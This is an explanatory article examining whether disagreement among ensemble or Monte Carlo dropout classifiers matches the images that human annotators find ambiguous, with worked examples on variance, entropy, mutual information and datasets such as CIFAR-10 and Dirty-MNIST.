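# Does predictive variance in image classifiers pick out the images that people also find ambiguous?

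## What is being compared, and where did the idea come from?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Two networks that learn from the same examples but start from different random settings give slightly different answers to the same picture. A picture's predictive variance is how much the answers for it vary. To measure it, researchers either train several networks separately (an ensemble) or run one network many times with different units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

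People also give different answers to the same picture. Suppose fifty people label a blurred 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a small animal, and thirty choose "cat" while twenty choose "dog". These votes are made up, but in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) found that cat and dog are among the pairs people disagree on in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of that size. Would the classifier's answers vary a lot on this photograph, and very little on one that all fifty people call a truck?

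If predictive variance picked out the images people find ambiguous, that would be useful, because collecting fifty human votes per image costs money, while running a network a few extra times takes only computing time. Singh and Pakrashi argue that some existing systems already assume a model's uncertainty matches what people find difficult. They list programs that choose which images to send out for labelling, classifiers that withhold an answer when uncertainty is high, and clinical tools that show doctors only the uncertain cases.

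### Class probabilities and labels

A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns those numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For the blurred animal, the shares might be 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for all other classes combined. The classifier predicts the class with the largest share, here "cat", and engineers often treat that share as the classifier's confidence.

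An image classifier can be highly confident and still be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that a network called EfficientNet misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

One network's probabilities also contain no information about variance. Five networks might each give the animal a 0.60 chance of being a cat. Five others might give it 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20. Both groups average 0.60, but the first has zero predictive variance and the second has a lot.

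Datasets usually record human judgments as hard labels, each a single class that counts as the right answer. A soft label stores a distribution over the classes, usually the vote shares, so the animal's soft label is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. The choice of label affects which predictions receive a low penalty in training. Under the hard label "cat", the standard penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to cat, so moving from 0.60 to 0.99 on cat cuts the penalty from 0.51 to 0.01. Under the soft label, the penalty is the average of minus the logarithm for cat and for dog, weighted by vote share. The same move, with the remaining probability on dog, now raises the penalty from 0.67 to 1.85. The penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the vote shares exactly.

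Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argued in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* for collecting the whole distribution of people's votes on each image. They reasoned that training on the majority label is optimal only if every other class truly has probability zero for that image, and people's votes often suggest otherwise. Accuracy scores don't reveal this problem, because two networks that both rank "cat" first for an image labelled "cat" get the same score, even if one spreads its remaining probability over "truck" and the other over "dog".

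### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly classify uncertainty by whether more information would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because even the best possible model of the coin gives each side a probability of one half. Their example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, is a person who knows no Swahili and may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on so little data that the estimate itself is uncertain.

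Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to images. They described aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model, which enough data would eliminate. *JUCAL* (2026), a more recent paper on classifiers, explains that someone who knew for certain that a blurred picture of an animal shows a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even though either answer could be right.

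This makes a match between predictive variance and human ambiguity seem less natural than it did at first. When people's votes split because a picture is blurred, the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But disagreement between networks is usually used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and networks that had all learned the 60/40 chance would agree perfectly.

That contrast is only approximate, though. Votes can also split because some voters lack knowledge. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, assume that this plays little part when the pictures show cars and airplanes, but they acknowledge that their measure of human uncertainty cannot separate lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the image. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a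 program has one measurement per case but can be separated when it has two. Similarly, a sharper photograph of the same animal would let the fifty voters tell which class it belongs to.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that two words are too few for the quantities researchers use them to describe. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the evaluation labels, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and the current model's estimate of that remaining uncertainty. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ. In the paper's terms, human votes form a reference distribution outside the model, class probabilities express the model's beliefs, and the two need not match. I think the comparison with human votes should start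 from this distinction, because whether the two match on a given set of images can't be inferred from the terminology and has to be tested.

### The digit displays

The belief that variance marks ambiguous images owes much to two papers that used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) wanted a better measure of uncertainty than the softmax output, which they said people often mistake for confidence. A network applies a single learned function even to inputs far from its training data, where it can give a class a probability of 1 without justification. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on after training and looking at how much the outputs vary.

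For their demonstration, they trained a standard digit network and made twelve images by rotating a picture of the digit 1 in steps. They ran each image through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the leftmost image, the scores for class 1 were well separated from those for the other digits. Around the middle of the series, the scores of different digits overlapped, and the probability of a class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1 from one run to the next. They wrote that returning "5" there would be unreasonable, and that one would expect the model to request a label from an outside annotator. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that a post office sorting letters by zip code could pass uncertain inputs to a human.

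Nobody was asked to label the twelve images, and it is far from clear that people would have disagreed about them, since a tilted stroke still looks like a stroke. The network was trained on ordinary handwriting, so the scatter may only reflect an orientation that was rare in its training data.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used separately trained networks instead. They measured how far the networks' class probabilities diverged on each test digit, then displayed two rows of the digits with the least disagreement above two rows with the most. In a second display, they sorted the digits by the confidence of the predicted label. They concluded that both measures "capture meaningful ambiguity".

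The paper called this a qualitative way to evaluate uncertainty. It relied on looking at the selected digits and did not compare either ranking with human votes. It also used "ambiguity" to cover more than bad handwriting. It included the same displays for pictures of letters, which the networks had never seen in training. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. People who know the alphabet can easily read most of those letters, so high disagreement on them indicates unfamiliar input. According to the paper's closing discussion, training each network with a suitable penalty captures ambiguity in the labels, while averaging over several networks captures uncertainty about the model.

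The claim about digits may still be correct, and people may well have misread some of the digits with the most disagreement. But the bottom rows show only extreme cases, so they can't tell us how many ambiguous digits the ensemble agreed on. Finding those digits requires people's votes on every image in a test set, and Peterson and colleagues published such votes for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs only in 2019.

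### Error, disagreement and the value of a second opinion

In the post office example, passing a letter to a clerk when the network's predictions vary across dropout runs makes sense if the network is likely to misread the zip code and the clerk is likely to read it correctly. People don't have to disagree about the handwriting, and if they do, the clerk may do no better than the network. So it helps to distinguish whether the model is likely to be wrong, whether people disagree, and whether a human reviewer would do better.

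Suppose the recorded label for the blurred animal is "cat", the majority choice, and the network answers "cat" with a probability of 0.99. The network's answer counts as correct even though people disagree about the image. A reviewer drawn from the same fifty voters would contradict the recorded label 40% of the time, so deferral (leaving the decision to a person) would lower the measured accuracy. The tilted 1 is probably the opposite case, in which the network is wrong, people agree, and almost any reviewer would fix the mistake.

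Real test sets contain many images of the first sort. Singh and Pakrashi ran eight classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test photographs and found 5,044 on which all eight chose the same class but the human voters disagreed. The classifiers were wrong on only 8 of these. One dissenting vote out of about fifty counted as disagreement, so people largely agreed on many of the 5,044. Even so, the result shows that human disagreement can have little to do with a classifier's errors.

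A model's uncertainty is also a poor substitute for its error rate. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that researchers repeatedly confuse the two. An uncertainty score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns, and those can be badly wrong.

Whether a reviewer would do better depends on the reviewer as much as on the model. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat the choice of cases to automate as an optimisation problem, and they stress that solving it requires estimates of both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case. In the simplest version, a case should go to a person when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by enough to justify asking. Predictive variance can at best help estimate the model's chance of error. Mendes and colleagues sort images into a grid by whether the annotators' combined answer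 and the model's answer match the true class. Review improves the result when the annotators are right and the model is wrong, and worsens it in the opposite case.

### Scoring the match

Once every image has a score for human disagreement and another for predictive variance, researchers measure how well the two agree. Five invented images are enough to explain the usual measures.

| Image | Human disagreement | Predictive variance |
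|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.004 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.050 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fall along a straight line. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Here it is about 0.82, because although both scores put the images in the same order, image E's variance is so much larger than the rest that no straight line fits well. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's version) replaces each score with its rank before computing the same quantity, so it is 1 for this table. If C and D swapped variances, it would fall to 0.9. Mendes and colleagues report Pearson correlations, while Singh and Pakrashi report Spearman's, so 0.3 in one paper does not mean the same degree of match as 0.3 in the other.

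The third number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. It requires dividing the images into disputed and undisputed, so suppose D and E count as disputed. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed image has a higher variance than a randomly chosen undisputed one, with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC for the table is 1, because the disputed image has the higher variance in all six pairings of D or E with A, B or C. After the swap of C and D, this is true of five of the six pairings, and the AUC is 0.83.

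An AUC depends on how many people must dissent before an image counts as disputed, since a threshold of one in fifty gives a very different set of images from a threshold of twenty in fifty. It also depends on the target, because the same variance scores can produce one AUC for finding disputed images and another for finding the classifier's mistakes. A good result on mistakes is therefore no evidence about disputes.

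The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the disputed images are. If 50 of 1,000 images are disputed, a variance threshold that flags 80% of the disputed images and 20% of the others will flag 40 disputed images and 190 undisputed ones. About one in six flagged images would then be disputed.

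## How is predictive variance computed, and what does it respond to?

Ensembles take more compute to train than Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network but runs it many times on each image. Predictions vary for different reasons in the two methods, and there are several ways to turn the predicted probabilities into a score.

### Training an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several copies of one network design, and they recommend using five. Each copy starts with different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains separately on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order. An optional step adds slightly altered training images designed to raise the network's penalty. For a new image, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities for each class.

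Older ensemble methods often train each member on different data. Each member gets N images drawn at random with replacement from a set of N, so it sees only about 63% of the distinct images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the training images produced enough variety by themselves. The members of a standard ensemble therefore all learn from the same images and labels.

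*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) gives one definition of epistemic uncertainty as how much a classifier's predictions would vary if researchers could repeatedly redraw the training set. Nobody can do that in practice, and the variance across an ensemble trained on a single dataset only approximates it.

Five networks need five times the training, storage and computation of one, and the gain in accuracy shrinks quickly as members are added. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. An ensemble can be large enough to give a good average prediction but too small to estimate the variance well. If the members' probabilities followed a bell curve, a variance computed from five of them would typically be off by about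 70% of its true value, compared with about 14% for a hundred. Random errors of this size in each image's variance lower its correlation with any other measure, including human disagreement.

### Why the members differ

We can picture each possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a map, with the training loss as its height. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. The map has many separate valleys, which researchers call basins or modes, and networks in several of them can fit the training images well.

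*Deep Ensembles* (2019), a DeepMind paper, compared networks by their predictions. Networks with different random starts ended up in entirely different modes, while networks saved at different moments of a single training run made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also describes ensemble members as reliably reaching different basins. It cites a 2020 observation that when two runs share the early part of their training, one can move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's without meeting a high penalty.

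The variance of an ensemble depends partly on the weights its networks start from. For CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks from scratch for 200 passes through the training data. For ImageNet, they started from a single published, pretrained network and trained for 50 more passes. Networks that start from the same trained weights probably stay more similar than networks that start from random ones, so the variance of a five-network ensemble may not be comparable across the two datasets.

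### Running one network many times

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. For each training image, the program randomly decides, for each unit in the layers that use dropout, whether to set its output to zero. After training, engineers normally leave all units on and scale the weights down to compensate, which gives one fixed answer per image.

Gal and Ghahramani run the network T times, making a new random dropout draw each time, and compute the average and variance of the T sets of class probabilities. A network built with dropout needs no changes or retraining for this. They used T = 100 for the rotated digit, while Mucsányi and colleagues used 30 in one of their dropout-based methods.

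The runs can happen in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow, but the total computation does. In timings that Mucsányi and colleagues published for ImageNet, dropout took 2.12 seconds per batch of images, about 35 times as long as the 0.06 seconds for a single ordinary network. Dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble of five networks, but the ensemble needs only five runs per image, so dropout can lose some of that saving if the classifier has many images to process.

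Gal and Ghahramani derived the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which treats the weights as uncertain and averages over all the settings that are plausible given the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation. They argued that any sensible Bayesian approximation has to depend on the training data, and that engineers often fix the dropout rate without using the data. In that case, they found it more plausible to regard the runs as an ensemble of networks that share their weights.

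The rate certainly affects the result. When a program drops a unit 10% of the time, the variance of that unit's contribution is 0.09 times the square of its full value, and at 50% it is 0.25 times the square. An engineer who raises the rate can increase the variance on every image without the network having become any more ignorant. (A uniform increase would leave the order of the images alone, but nothing guarantees that the increase is uniform.)

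Evidence also suggests that dropout samples too narrow a range of networks. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) used a second network to turn points on a map into pictures of digits, and plotted a dropout network's uncertainty at each point. They found gaps in the uncertainty, which they took as a sign that dropout misses part of what a full Bayesian treatment would include, and suggested combining several dropout networks into an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a related weakness when they showed letters to networks trained on digits. Adding members to an ensemble spread its averaged predictions over more classes much faster than adding runs did for dropout, which still gave nearly certain answers for some letters. *Deep Ensembles* suggests a possible reason, which is that the family of approximations that includes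 dropout tends to stay within a single mode.

### Shared networks and mixed designs

An ensemble needs less computation if its members share most of one network and split only at the end into several output layers, called heads. One run then yields several sets of probabilities. In the version that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, training compares the average of the heads with the label. The method takes hardly longer than running an ordinary network, but the heads may barely differ. On CIFAR-10, the average variance per class was about 0.0025 for five separate networks, 0.0021 for dropout and 0.0000001 for the heads. The individual predictions of the heads and of the separate networks were about equally spread over the classes, so the heads' variance was low because they gave almost the same uncertain prediction, not because they were more certain. Such small variances could still rank images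 usefully, but that would need testing.

Researchers can also compare networks with different architectures (arrangements of layers), in which case the variance includes the effects of design. Suppose one architecture usually gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 and another usually gives 0.80. When both prefer the same class, the variance for that class is still about 0.009, more than three times the CIFAR-10 average for separate networks of one design. A single weak network can also create variance on images that the stronger networks all classify well.

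### Turning several predictions into one score

Let p(m, c) be the probability that member m gives to class c, and mean(c) its average over the M members. The variance for that class is

variance(c) = average over members of (p(m, c) − mean(c))²

Smith and Gal average the variances over all classes to get one number per image. This number is small when there are many classes and only a few receive much probability. Some researchers instead take the variance of the last layer's raw scores, before the softmax function, which can give a very different result. For example, if two members' raw scores for cat exceed those for dog by 5 and by 10, those gaps have a variance of 6.25. But the resulting probabilities for cat are 0.993 and 0.99995, and their variance is about 0.00001.

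Predictive entropy uses only the averaged prediction:

entropy = − sum over classes of mean(c) × log₂ mean(c)

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, 1 bit when two classes share it equally, and about 3.3 bits when ten do. (Papers that use natural logarithms report values about 0.69 times as large.) Mutual information subtracts the entropy that the members have individually:

mutual information = entropy of the average − average of the members' entropies

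The name "mutual information" comes from the Bayesian view. Smith and Gal describe it as how much one would learn about the network's weights from the image's label. When the members give different probabilities, the label is evidence for some of them over others. If they all give the same probabilities, it provides no such evidence, so the mutual information is zero.

Mucsányi and colleagues show that, for a finite set of members, mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions. This is the average of each member's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mean prediction, which is the sum over classes of p(m, c) × log₂(p(m, c) / mean(c)). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by the sum of these divergences. With a fixed number of members, the sum and the average rank images in the same order, so their display of digits ranked the images exactly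 as mutual information would.

Variance and mutual information are closely related. When Smith and Gal replaced the logarithm in the formula for mutual information with the first term of its series expansion, they got the sum of the class variances. They offered this as a reason why variance, which they considered a rather improvised measure, had worked well in earlier research.

The approximation is poor for small probabilities, though. In a choice between cat and dog, if two members assign probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 to cat, the variance is 0.0100 and the mutual information is about 0.03 bits. If they assign 0.01 and 0.19 instead, the variance falls to 0.0081 but the mutual information rises to about 0.08 bits. The two scores can therefore rank the same two images in opposite orders, because mutual information gives more weight to a member that assigns a noticeable probability to a class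 the others put near zero.

To compute vote entropy, each member votes for its most probable class, and the score is the entropy of the vote shares. This resembles the usual measure of human disagreement. Because the score ignores the probabilities behind each vote, it also avoids the problem that architectures differ in how confident their predictions tend to be. Singh and Pakrashi's count of photographs on which eight classifiers all chose the same class is a count of images with zero vote entropy.

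With five members voting on two classes, vote entropy can take only three values: 0 bits for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for four against one, and 0.97 for three against two. Counting votes also exaggerates small differences between members and hides large ones. Two members that give "cat" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote, for an entropy of 1 bit, while two that give it 0.95 and 0.55 vote the same way, for an entropy of zero.

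### Three images, two members

Three new invented images illustrate how the scores can differ. Each shows either a cat or a dog, and the ensemble has two members.

| Image | Probability of cat | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.2025 |
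| C | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0 |

On image A, both members give even odds. On image B, each is nearly sure, but they contradict each other. The averaged prediction is 0.50 for both images, so they have the same predictive entropy and the same top-class confidence, which is the largest probability in the averaged prediction. The variance differs between A and B, but it is the same for A as for C, where both members are nearly sure of a cat. If the members are right about A, people's votes on it should split evenly, yet the variance doesn't identify A as ambiguous.

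Smith and Gal give a realistic version of A, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. They expect such a digit to have high predictive entropy and low mutual information. That made mutual information useful to them, because they wanted to detect images manipulated to fool the network, and flagging a naturally ambiguous digit would have been a false alarm. Someone looking for images that people disagree about would want to flag that digit.

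The law of total variance explains the pattern. Write p for a member's probability of cat, pick one member at random, and let its probabilities decide between cat and dog. If a cat counts as 1 and a dog as 0, then

mean(p) × (1 − mean(p)) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total variance of the answer. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within the members, and the second is the disagreement between them. The first term equals mean(p) minus the mean of p², and the second equals the mean of p² minus the square of mean(p). When they are added, the mean of p² cancels, which leaves the left side.

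For image A, this gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, for B, 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, and for C, 0.0475 = 0.0475 + 0. Predictive entropy splits the same way, into the average member entropy plus the mutual information.

The equation also caps the variance at mean(p)(1 − mean(p)). If an ensemble gives cat an average probability of 0.95, the variance can't exceed 0.0475, however much its members differ. High variance therefore requires an average prediction near the middle, so every image with high variance also has fairly high entropy, although images like A have high entropy without high variance. In a test set of mostly easy images, this limit alone brings the two scores closer together, because both are near zero on the easy images.

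On real images, the members seem to be individually unsure on mostly the same images on which they disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues compared average member entropy, which measures how unsure the members are individually, with mutual information, which measures how much they disagree, for twelve ways of producing multiple predictions. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. So the variance may still be higher on ambiguous photographs in practice, even though its formula doesn't require this.

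Predictive variance also falls as the amount of training data grows. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained ensembles on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the average variance on the test set was 0.0106. It fell to 0.0042 with half of the images and to 0.0025 with all of them. A measure of what the model hasn't learned ought to behave this way. But average member entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, also fell by almost two thirds between the smallest training set and the full one, even though the test images were the same. At least part of what it measured was therefore lack of training.

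### Which score did a paper test?

Papers in this field often use "uncertainty" to refer to different scores. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked digits by disagreement but compared familiar with unfamiliar images using predictive entropy and top-class confidence. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) uses the word to mean entropy in classifying skin lesions and total variance in predicting scores on Alzheimer's tests. Smith and Gal noted that three earlier papers on manipulated images had each used a different measure: mutual information, variance, and average member entropy, which does not capture disagreement between members.

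"Predictive variance" can also mean a total that includes noise in the data as well as the spread between predictions. When a network predicts a number instead of a class, Gal and Ghahramani use the phrase for the spread across runs plus a constant that represents the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues likewise add the variance that each network predicts to the spread of the networks' means. For a choice between two classes, the corresponding total is mean(p)(1 − mean(p)), which is 0.25 for both A and B, so a finding about that total doesn't show that disagreement between members was responsible.

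A good benchmark result listed under "deep ensemble" may come from the entropy or top-class confidence of the averaged prediction, and the variance of the same five networks may have done considerably worse. Mucsányi and colleagues computed up to fourteen scores for each method that produces multiple predictions and, in their main comparisons, reported the one that did best on the task. The best score was often not the one recommended on theoretical grounds. Scores based on disagreement were among the worst predictors of an ensemble's mistakes on ImageNet.

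## Why should variance rise on ambiguous images, and why might it not?

On the textbook view, predictive variance should not depend on how ambiguous an image is. Variance measures disagreement between networks, which reflects epistemic uncertainty and shrinks as training data accumulate. When people disagree about how to label a blurred photograph, their disagreement reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data does not reduce.

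Separating the two kinds of uncertainty has practical uses. Paying an expert to label a training image achieves little if no expert could settle what it shows. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that if a classifier is unsure because an object is unfamiliar, a person may recognise it, but if something hides the object, only a new picture will help. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), a paper on programs that label every pixel of an image, treats the aleatoric estimate as the natural match for disagreement among annotators. If the textbook view were exactly right, predictive variance would be the wrong half of the decomposition to compare with human votes.

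### Ambiguity makes estimates noisier

A little statistics is enough to show that the separation can't be that clean. Suppose a training set contains n images of one type, so similar that a classifier treats them all alike. Each has the label "cat" with probability p and "dog" otherwise. The classifier's natural estimate of p is the share of cat labels. If researchers drew the training set again, they would get a different share. A single label, counted as 1 for cat and 0 for dog, has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent labels divides that by n. So the variance of the estimate is

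variance = p(1 − p) / n

The numerator is largest when the labels split evenly and zero when they all agree, and the denominator is the amount of data. Uncertainty about p is epistemic, since more data removes it, but its size also depends on how ambiguous the images are. With equal amounts of data, a type of image whose labels split evenly has about five times the variance of one whose labels split 95 to 5.

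Amounts of data are rarely equal, though. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Type of image | p | n | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, common | 0.50 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.007 bits |
| Clear, common | 0.95 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.007 bits |
| Ambiguous, rare | 0.50 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.22 bits |
| Clear, rare | 0.95 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.13 bits |

The clear but rare type has almost five times the variance of the ambiguous but common one. Any type with p = 0.95 and fewer than 19 training images has higher variance than an evenly split type with 100. If image types in a dataset differ more in rarity than in ambiguity, ranking them by variance will mostly sort them by rarity.

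More data doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If every type had ten times as many images, every variance would fall to a tenth and the order would stay the same. Variance does approach zero as data accumulate, as the textbook view holds, but a rank correlation or an AUC depends only on order, so variance could keep matching human disagreement however large the training set became.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) approximates mutual information, in natural-log units, as half the sum, over classes, of each class's variance divided by its average probability. With p(1 − p)/n as the variance, cat contributes (1 − p)/(2n) and dog contributes p/(2n). The total is 1/(2n), which, unlike the variance, does not depend on p. This is why the two common types in the table have the same mutual information, although one is far more ambiguous. The approximation is rough for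 four images, where the exact values still differ, but by much less than the variances.

If this simple model is a fair guide, variance should match human disagreement better than mutual information does, because variance is capped when the average probability is near 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens call this cap boundary suppression and regard it as a defect. In their application, grading eye disease from retinal photographs, it could hide disagreement about a rare but dangerous grade. But it might help someone looking for disputed images, because it limits the scores of images that the ensemble classifies with near certainty.

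The formula describes the variance across redrawn training sets, but the members of a standard ensemble all train on the same labels. If each member simply computed the share of cat labels, they would agree perfectly whatever p was. The formula also holds, almost unchanged, for a Bayesian who starts out thinking every value of p equally likely: after n labels, the remaining variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(n + 3). Only experiments can settle whether random starting weights and random image order produce a similar spread.

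### One label per image

The p in the formula is also the share of recorded labels that are "cat", which may differ from the share of people who would choose "cat". Suppose fifty people vote on each image of a type that splits them 60 to 40 in favor of "cat", and the dataset keeps only the majority choice. About nine in ten of the labels will then be "cat", so the ambiguity term p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to 0.09 before training begins.

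Flexible networks can become certain even about ambiguous training images. Suppose a training set contains 100 near-identical pictures, 50 labelled "cat" and 50 labelled "dog". A network that can't tell them apart does best by giving cat a probability of 0.5 every time, for an average penalty of 0.69. A network with enough capacity can use accidental details of each picture, such as a patch of background, to fit every label with a probability near 1. Its penalty is then close to zero, so training pushes the network towards this solution. Because each image has only one label, the training data contain no evidence against the network's certainty.

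On a new picture of the same type, each member's answer then depends on which accidental details it learned. If five members each chose between the two labels independently and with equal probability, they would all agree one time in sixteen. But they share a design and a training set, so their choices are probably not independent. If each has a 90% chance of choosing "cat" on some picture, all five agree 59% of the time. The variance is zero if all five give "cat" a probability of 0.99, and about 0.23 if three give it 0.99 and two give it 0.01. Two equally ambiguous pictures can therefore land at opposite ends of the ranking by chance.

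If each image has only one label, the labels can't show whether the images are ambiguous or the classifier just can't tell them apart. Suppose every image in one collection is a toss-up between cat and dog, while in another, half the images are plainly cats and half plainly dogs, but the classifier can't tell which are which. With one label per image, both collections look like an even mix of cat and dog labels. With two independent labels per image, the labels agree half the time in the ambiguous collection and always in the clear one.

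*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) builds a method on this kind of information. The method guarantees that its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty matches the true average over the images that receive a given prediction, without assumptions about the data distribution. Its main stated limitation is that the full method requires several independent labels for each image. A few labels per image can give a useful separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but the amount of data needed grows with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels. For ten classes, that factor is 100 with two labels per image and 1,000 with three.

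*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) points out that a 50/50 class distribution can mean either that the model is confused or that the image is ambiguous, and that no calculation on that distribution alone can distinguish the two. The paper calls this the "algebraic trap". It takes the distribution of labels that annotators would give as the true ambiguity, and defines epistemic uncertainty by how far the model's distribution is from it. Under this definition, an ensemble whose members all confidently agree could have high epistemic uncertainty but zero variance.

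### Ambiguous digits

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) thought the difference between ambiguity and unfamiliarity was hard to see in clean datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, so in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* they built a dataset to show it. They used a network that compresses a picture of a digit into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a picture. By mixing the lists of two different digits, they got pictures that look partly like each. They then drew several labels for each picture from the class probabilities of an ensemble of existing digit classifiers. The resulting dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. Dirty-MNIST combines it with an equal number of ordinary MNIST digits.

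They discarded the classifiers that had supplied the labels and trained new ones on Dirty-MNIST. For a single network, the entropy of the class probabilities was low on ordinary digits and high on the most ambiguous ones. On pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, it ranged from low to high. Entropy therefore distinguished clothing from digits with an AUC of only about 0.84. A score based on how close a picture's internal representation is to those of the training pictures reached 0.999 with a suitable network. But that score could not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones, because both were familiar.

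The paper illustrates ensemble disagreement with a simpler example, in which five networks learn to label points on a line as 0 or 1. The training data contain both labels near −4 and 4, and no points between −2 and 2. Mutual information is high only between −2 and 2, where the networks extrapolate differently. Predictive entropy is high there and at the ambiguous points near −4 and 4.

Experiments on digits suggest the same, though less directly. When networks were trained on a tenth of Dirty-MNIST, the average entropy of a single network on the test set was 0.83, while the average mutual information of a five-network ensemble was 0.029, even though half the test pictures came from the ambiguous collection. In another experiment, a program repeatedly chose pictures to have labelled from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. When it chose by the entropy of one network, accuracy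 never exceeded 50%. Choosing by the mutual information of a three-network ensemble worked far better, which Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to this method not favouring ambiguous pictures.

This is the best demonstration of the textbook view, but the way the researchers made the dataset favours that view. To remove junk images, they filtered the mixed digits by an ensemble's mutual information. Presumably this removed pictures on which the classifiers disagreed strongly, some of which may also have been ambiguous to people. Drawing several labels per picture also gave the new networks a chance to learn that a picture's label was disputed, which ordinary hard labels don't. And the labels came from networks, not people, so the experiment can't show whether entropy or disagreement would have matched people's answers.

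### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

Some researchers doubt that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) compare two states of belief about an image type. In the first, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. In the second, p is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds. The second state reflects more knowledge, because it rules out ambiguity. Yet mutual information is 0.28 bits in the first state and 1 bit, the maximum, in the second. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge. Variance has the same problem, since it is 0.083 in the first state and 0.25 in the second.

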